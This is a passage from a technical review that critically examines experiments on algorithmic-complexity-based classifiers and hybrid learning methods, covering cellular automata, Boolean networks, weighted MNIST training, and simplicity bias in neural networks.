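In the next task, the classifier must identify the first row of an image, while the rule varies. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues chose ten random 12-bit strings as first rows and made the images by running rules picked at random from the first 128 for four steps. They removed the first row from each image because it would have given away the answer. They report using 200 images for training and 200 for testing. With 200 test images, every score would be a multiple of half a percent, but the best network's 60.11% and an exhaustive search's 97.75% are not. The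 scores fit a test set of 178 images, of which the best network classified 107 correctly, the algorithmic classifier 170 and the exhaustive search 174.

The classifier used strong conditional BDM, which needs a table of how often one block leads to another. They built the table by running all 4,096 strings of 12 bits through the same rules that had produced the test images. It has 528,384 entries, which is 4,096 × 129, so it seems to include one rule too many. They kept only the middle six columns, to avoid problems at the edges, and gave any pair missing from the table a value of 20 bits. The search set the left six bits of each representative, then the right six, and recovered exactly the ten original strings. Each half has only 64 settings, so trying them all is easy and the order makes no difference.

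The classifier thus had a nearly complete record of how the test images could arise, while the networks had about 200 examples and no information about the rules. Ten strings and 128 rules allow only 1,280 images, so a network trained on all of them would have seen every test image. The classifier's 35-point lead therefore comes from what the table contains and is little evidence of which method learns better.

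Exhaustive search is a better comparison because it uses the same knowledge as the classifier. It looks for a string that could have produced the image, with no loss function or training, and it made 4 mistakes compared with the classifier's 8. Some mistakes are unavoidable because different strings can produce the same image. Rule 0, for example, turns everything white. The classifier's extra mistakes may come from looking up the two halves of an image separately, which ignores that the same rule must have produced both.

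The convolutional network scored only 18.5%. It pools each filter's results over the image, which discards much of the information about position, and position identifies a starting string. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues expected this failure because the network was built to detect rules.

They then tried twenty strings of 24 bits with the same table. The classifier scored 96.56%, and the better of two networks scored 64.11%. Cellular automata work locally, so a table of short blocks also applies to longer rows. The test included no rules outside the table.

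### Boolean networks

A Boolean network consists of nodes that are either on or off. At each step, every node applies a fixed logical function to the states of its input nodes. In two of the tasks, the networks have four nodes with two inputs each, and all nodes are off at the start. The data are the 40 bits that record the nodes' states over ten steps. The nodes use four functions: And, Or, Nand (on unless both inputs are on) and Xor (on if exactly one input is on). In one task the class is the list of functions and the wiring is random, while in the other the class is the wiring and the functions are random. Each task has 200 training examples and 2,000 test examples.

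Hernández-Orozco and colleagues again built a table from the generating process. Each of the four nodes can have any of 6 pairs of inputs and any of 4 functions, so there are 24^4 = 331,776 possible networks, and they ran them all. For each wiring and output, the table gives the number of ways to assign functions to the nodes so that the wiring produces that output. The classifier picks the wiring with the highest count, which is the one that makes the output most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Because the table comes from the exact process that generated the test data, hardly any method could do better if the ten wirings are the right ones. The score of 72.4% is therefore probably close to the limit for this task, and the lead of almost 40 points shows how much the table helps.

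When the class is the list of functions, the same kind of table brought no advantage. The neural network, trained on 200 examples, classified 23 more of the 2,000 examples correctly, a difference that could be chance. This task is easier to learn from examples than the wiring task because Nand is the only one of the four functions that turns a node on when both inputs are off, so the first step shows which nodes have it. The first step also shows this in the wiring task, but the functions there are random, so it gives no information about the wiring.

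Only Nand gets the network out of the all-off state, but the description of the wiring task mistakenly attributes this to Xor and therefore requires each list to include Xor. If Xor were required and Nand optional, 65 of the 175 possible lists would leave every node off forever, and no classifier could average more than about 67%. The reported score is 72.4%, so the experiment presumably required Nand.

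The last task is to tell whether the nodes of a 24-node network have one, two or three inputs. It has 300 training and 300 test examples, each a string of 240 bits. The algorithmic classifier computes the BDM score of the whole string and picks the class with the nearest mean score (2,671 for one input, 4,937 for two and 6,838 for three). No other classification task uses this method. The CTM values come from Turing machines, not Boolean networks, so the CTM table contains no record of the networks that generated the strings.

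The idea is that networks with more inputs per node take more information to describe. A node with k inputs needs 2^k bits for its function and log₂ of the number of possible input sets for its wiring. For 24 nodes, the total is about 158 bits with one input per node, 291 with two and 456 with three. The printed formula is wrong because it does not treat the nodes as independent, but it ranks the three classes in the same order. Networks with one input per node also tend to freeze in one state, while those with three tend to be chaotic. The classifier did well on these two classes and worse on networks with two inputs per node, which lie between them.

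BDM's score of 70%, against 43% for the best neural network, is real evidence that it measures something useful, but that may be mere repetition. The class means are consistent with a 12-bit window that slides along the string, with about 33 bits for each different block. They would then correspond to roughly 80, 150 and 200 different blocks out of a possible 229, and simply counting the different blocks might work about as well. When Hernández-Orozco and colleagues replaced BDM with entropy, accuracy fell to 37.66%, close to chance, but they do not say how long the blocks were. The entropy of single bits cannot show that whole states repeat, whereas entropy computed over the same 12-bit windows could. The two neural networks received only the raw bits, and they fitted almost all the training examples without generalizing. A network that also received a measure of repetition would have been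 a fairer comparison, although the idea of measuring complexity did come from the theory.

### The "test set" formula and replication

By definition, the algorithmic classifier chooses its representatives by minimizing the loss over the training set, but the formulas printed for the experiments sum over the "test set". Taken literally, this would mean that the classifier was trained on the examples used to grade it. The wording appears in both the journal version and the preprint, Hernández-Orozco, Zenil and colleagues (2019), *Algorithmic Probability-guided Supervised Machine Learning on Non-differentiable Spaces*.

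The suggestion that the classifier was fitted to the test set is probably a slip. One formula has the training set on the left-hand side and the test set on the right. In the task with eleven rules, the classifier also did better on the training images (99.27%) than on the test images (98.1%), which would be surprising if it had been fitted to the test images. With only 275 training images, this is weak evidence. Fitting to the test set would matter little for the starting strings, since the representatives came out as the true strings. The published data statement lists only the source of some handwritten digits used in another experiment, so readers cannot rerun the classifiers on the original images to check.

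No one appears to have independently replicated these experiments. Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) list the 2021 work among the applications of BDM in *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation Using a Reusable Code-Based Block Decomposition Method*, but they do not repeat the experiments, and their co-authors include Hernández-Orozco and Zenil. They correct the definition of conditional CTM by counting only machines that start from the given input. They say that computing the full general conditional table, which the group lacked in 2021, is still "prohibitively expensive beyond very small domains", and suggest sampling machines for one input at a time instead.

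## Whether hybrids generalize and explain better than deep learning

The methods described so far replace gradient descent. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also propose two hybrids that add program length to ordinary machine learning. One penalizes complex models. The other, which is the only one they tested, gives simple training examples more weight.

### A penalty on complex models

A common defense against overfitting is regularization. One adds a term to the cost that grows with the size or complexity of the model, so that training accepts a slightly worse fit in return for a simpler model. Ridge regression, for example, adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues use algorithmic complexity instead:

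new cost = J(M) + λK(M)

J can be any cost function, and λ sets how much reduction in error justifies one more bit of complexity. Ridge regression penalizes 0.4837 less than 0.5 because it is smaller, whereas a penalty on program length favors 0.5 because it is simply 0.1 in binary. If J is the sum of algorithmic losses and λ is 1, the new cost function is the minimum description length trade-off that justified the algorithmic loss. For other choices of J, the theory does not determine λ, and one has to find it by experiment.

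Because K changes in jumps, the new cost is not smooth even if J is. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues therefore suggest minimizing it by algorithmic search, which limits it to small models, and they report no experiment with it. Five years later, *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) still lists as one of its limitations that BDM cannot serve directly as a penalty in gradient-based training. For a large network, the penalty would also add little to existing ones, because BDM approaches entropy at that size and researchers have used entropy-based penalties on weights since the early 1990s.

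### Giving simple examples more weight

Algorithmic-probability weighting applies program length to the training data instead of the model. One computes the BDM score of each training example xᵢ once, before training, and multiplies the example's loss by a weight f that depends on the score:

weighted cost = Σ f(K(xᵢ)) × L(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

The weights stay constant during training, so a smooth cost remains smooth and gradient descent works as usual.

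The theoretical justification starts from an upper bound. Running the training procedure on the data produces the trained model, so

K(trained model) ≤ K(training data) + K(initial model) + a constant

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conclude that reducing the complexity of the training data makes the trained model simpler. But lowering an upper bound on the model's complexity need not make the model simpler, and weighting does not lower the bound, because the procedure still needs every example, if only to compute its score, and an example with a weight of 0.01 still affects the result. The method makes more sense as a rule of thumb for discounting noisy examples, which should work when noise makes examples more complex.

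Their experiment used noise of this kind on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They converted the images to black and white and shuffled 30% of the pixels in 40% of the training images, leaving the test images clean. Then they ranked the images of each digit by BDM and gave the most complex quarter a weight of 0.01, the next quarter 0.5 and the simpler half 2. They trained ten networks of increasing depth, up to ten layers, with and without these weights.

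The weighted networks were more accurate on the clean test images and on the corrupted training and validation images. The gain generally grew with depth, as expected, since deeper networks can fit more noise. But it dropped after four layers, which Hernández-Orozco and colleagues attribute to too few training rounds for the deeper networks. In a further comparison with a four-layer network, the gain was largest when 70% of the images had 40% of their pixels shuffled.

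The weights could produce this gain by reducing the influence of corrupted images. If every corrupted image scored higher than every clean image of the same digit, the corrupted images' share of the total weight would fall from 40% to about 7%. Any other score that detects shuffled pixels would also remove most of the noise. Counting isolated pixels might be enough, because shuffling scatters white pixels over the blank background. The entropy of single pixels would not work, because shuffling leaves the number of white pixels unchanged, but the entropy of small blocks would probably rise. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues report no results for weights based on entropy or any other score, so it is unclear whether algorithmic complexity contributed to the gain.

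They also left out other regularization to make the effect of the weights easier to see, so their result shows that weighting helps a network with no other protection against noise. They tried various weights on the validation images and reported the best, and they describe no comparable tuning for the unweighted networks. On clean data, the same weights would nearly discard the most complex quarter of each class, including genuine but unusual handwriting.

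### The argument for better generalization

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues are cautious about their results and do not affirm that their classifier "in its current form is better on any metric" than deep learning. They do argue that methods based on program length have the potential to generalize better. The argument needs four premises:

1. Computable processes produce the data.
2. Simple processes are more likely than complex ones.
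3. BDM can detect simple processes.
4. Networks trained by gradient descent capture only statistical regularities.

The assumption that the data are computable is easy to accept, but it favors neither hybrids nor deep learning. Any finite data set is computable, because a program can contain it and print it. Prediction depends on some computable process also governing the new data, and a neural network can represent such a process too, since a trained network is a program.

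The premise about simplicity comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. His ideal learner considers every program, gives short ones a higher prior probability, and discards those that the data contradict. If a computable process produces the data, the learner's total expected error is at most proportional to the complexity of that process. This guarantee is strong, but no computer can run the learner. The guarantee is also of little use for small data sets unless the process is simple, and how often real processes are simple is an empirical question.

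The premise about BDM holds at best for small objects, because BDM converges to entropy on large ones. But a hybrid meant to compete with deep learning would have to score large data sets or millions of weights.

The contrast with deep learning depends on the last premise, which appears in the title of Zenil's January 2026 paper, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. There is now considerable evidence against the premise, at least as a general statement about networks trained by gradient descent.

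### Trained networks are biased toward simple functions

Large neural networks often have more parameters than training examples and can memorize random labels, yet they usually predict new data well, which is a puzzle for learning theory. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied this puzzle using functions that map seven bits to one. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than guessing on the test half. The networks did much better when the target function was simple.

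To find out why, Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random 100 million times, without training, and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is an estimate of its complexity. Because the number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K, the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If functions were picked uniformly instead, almost all would be complex.

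They then weakened the bias by drawing the initial parameters from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but that no longer offset the huge number of complex ones. After training, these networks were significantly worse at predicting simple targets. Both the original and the modified networks did poorly on very complex targets. Widening the distribution also hurt performance on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. The experiment is convincing because it changes the strength of the bias without changing the number of layers or the training data.

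The factor 2^(−K) has the same form as algorithmic probability, so ordinary networks appear to have a version of the bias that Zenil's group wants to add to machine learning. Zenil could object to how Mingard and colleagues estimate K. They use a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which mostly detects repetition, so their result may show only a bias toward statistical simplicity. They say that other complexity measures give similar results, but this does not settle whether the networks favor short programs whose output looks irregular.

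Research on the inner workings of networks provides more direct evidence. Researchers analyzed a small network, built like a language model and trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. They found that it had learned an algorithm, based on Fourier transforms, that gives correct answers for sums that were not in the training data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, conjectures more generally that gradient descent implicitly searches for short programs and builds them up in the network's weights. Sakabe and colleagues cite this conjecture with approval, but nobody has proved it, and one algorithm in a small network does not show that large networks usually work this way.

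Zenil's own group has proposed a benchmark to address this question. In *From Distributions to Programs* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), a model has to predict the next row of a cellular automaton while the experimenter keeps the rule fixed and changes how the input rows are chosen. A model that has learned the rule should stay equally accurate, whereas one that relies on common patterns should get worse. The training rows would have to contain all eight neighborhoods, because no learner can determine the rule's output for one that is missing. The proposal is conceptual and includes no results for existing networks. It also acknowledges the research on simplicity bias, so the group treats the matter as more open than the title of the January paper suggests.

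### Compression without a penalty

In the 2026 study of binarized networks, Sakabe and colleagues tested Zenil's ideas on networks trained by gradient descent. Each weight in these networks takes one of two values, so BDM can be computed directly. They trained 200 networks of each design, stopping before the networks began to overfit. Throughout training, they cut the weight tables into 4-by-4 blocks, computed both BDM and entropy from the same blocks, and measured how closely each followed the training loss. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the correlations.

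| Training data | Weights in network | Entropy and loss | BDM and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 872 | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.77 to 0.86 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,872 | 0.74 to 0.79 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| Handwritten digits | 21,632 | 0.86 to 0.87 | 0.92 to 0.93 |
| Pictures of clothing | 3,872 | 0.03 to 0.17 | 0.30 to 0.46 |
| Activity data from phone sensors | 4,544 | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.74 |
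| Digits with shuffled labels | 3,872 | 0.60 to 0.66 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| Random images and labels | 3,872 | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.79 |

When the networks were trained on digits, their weights became simpler as the error fell, and BDM followed the loss more closely than entropy did. Sakabe and colleagues take this as evidence that learning is compression. If they are right, the study also weakens the contrast with deep learning, because ordinary gradient descent produced the compression without a complexity penalty in the loss function. If BDM's higher correlation reflects algorithmic structure that entropy misses, then networks trained by gradient descent acquire such structure, contrary to the fourth premise. Otherwise, the study does not show that BDM detects more than statistical structure. The study does not strictly contradict Zenil's January paper, because that paper is about large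 language models and these networks are tiny.

The results with random data make the compression hard to interpret. A network can only memorize random labels, which cannot be compressed, yet the BDM of its weights still fell with the loss. The correlation between BDM and loss was even higher than for pictures of clothing, where there was something to learn. Such a correlation is therefore not evidence that a network has found structure in its data. It also does not show how much simpler the weights became, because the researchers rescaled every series to run from 0 to 1.

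Sakabe and colleagues instead emphasize the gap between BDM and entropy, which nearly disappears in the two random controls. But the gap is also missing for the activity data, even though the networks classified 74% of those examples correctly, choosing among six activities. The researchers suggest that the regularities in these data may be mainly statistical, but say they have no definitive explanation.

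The gap on digits may have a simpler cause, which is that small networks have too few blocks for many to repeat. The first layer of the 3,872-weight network has 200 blocks, each with 65,536 possible patterns. The weights are random at the start of training, so nearly all the blocks differ and the entropy is close to its maximum. Entropy falls only when blocks begin to repeat, whereas BDM also falls when a simpler block replaces a complex one. The first layer of the largest network has 800 blocks, so repeats are more common, which would explain why the gap shrinks from 0.16 to 0.06. Entropy computed over 2-by-2 blocks, which have only 16 possible patterns, might follow the loss much better in small networks and would be a fairer comparison.

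### What the models explain

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues call their approach a "white-box" method, meaning that a user can see how the model relates to the data. How much a user can learn from this depends on the task.

In the best example, the task of identifying starting strings, each class representative turned out to be the true string. A user can read it, run the possible rules on it and check that they produce the images. In the Boolean-network tasks, the representatives are lists of functions or wiring diagrams, which are just as easy to read. In both cases the researchers had chosen a form of representative that could express the explanation, and supplied a table of how the data arise from it.

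The two recovered parameters of the differential equation are readable too. But most of the explanation of the data comes from the equations, which the researchers provided. Fitting the same equations by least squares would give the same kind of answer.

For each of the eleven cellular automata, the representative is a 16 by 16 image made of blocks typical of the rule. It can show a user which patterns led to a classification, but it does not give the rule itself, which would take only eight bits to specify. In the task of counting inputs per node, the whole model is three average BDM scores, which are easy to read but explain almost nothing about the networks.

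CTM could in principle explain more, because each score is based on a set of small programs that output the block. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues mention candidate generative models as an advantage of their approach. However, a five-state Turing machine that prints twelve pixels may be unrelated to the process that produced them. A table built from the actual process gives a more relevant explanation, but building it requires knowing the process.

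They also call the approach a "symbolic inference engine", which overstates what it does, because the classifiers compare stored scores and do not derive conclusions from rules or assemble new programs. The hybrids also add no transparency. Algorithmic-probability weighting produces an ordinary neural network, as hard to interpret as any other, and a complexity penalty would make the weights easier to compress but not necessarily easier to understand.

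### Later hybrids and language models

In 2025, Zenil's group published SuperARC, a test of intelligence based on algorithmic probability, and reported that its hybrid beat language models in a proof of concept. The group designed both the test and the hybrid, so success on an outside benchmark would be stronger evidence.

Case and Danger provide such evidence for AlexNot, another symbolic system, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). They built AlexNot without a neural network and tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. AlexNot uses evolutionary search to look for the program that best compresses the examples, so unlike the 2021 algorithmic search, it uses earlier results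 to improve its candidates.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time, or $0.000035, per puzzle. A combination of AlexNot and the neural system that had won the previous year's contest scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The difference between the two scores does not measure the neural system's contribution, because the leaderboard uses different puzzles. Like the lookup tables of 2021, AlexNot has some of the necessary knowledge built in. The puzzles use only basic concepts such as movement and counting, and pattern-matchers for such concepts guide the search. Still, AlexNot shows that a search for short programs can solve some unfamiliar problems cheaply and in a form people can read. Case and Danger call it a proof of concept and do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

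In his January paper, Zenil defines "symbolic model synthesis" as constructing and testing explicit generative structures, and accepts that a neural system can do this without a separate symbolic module. A language model that writes a program and checks the program's output against the data seems to qualify. The definition therefore separates systems that build and test explicit models from those that do not, and a network trained by gradient descent could be either kind.
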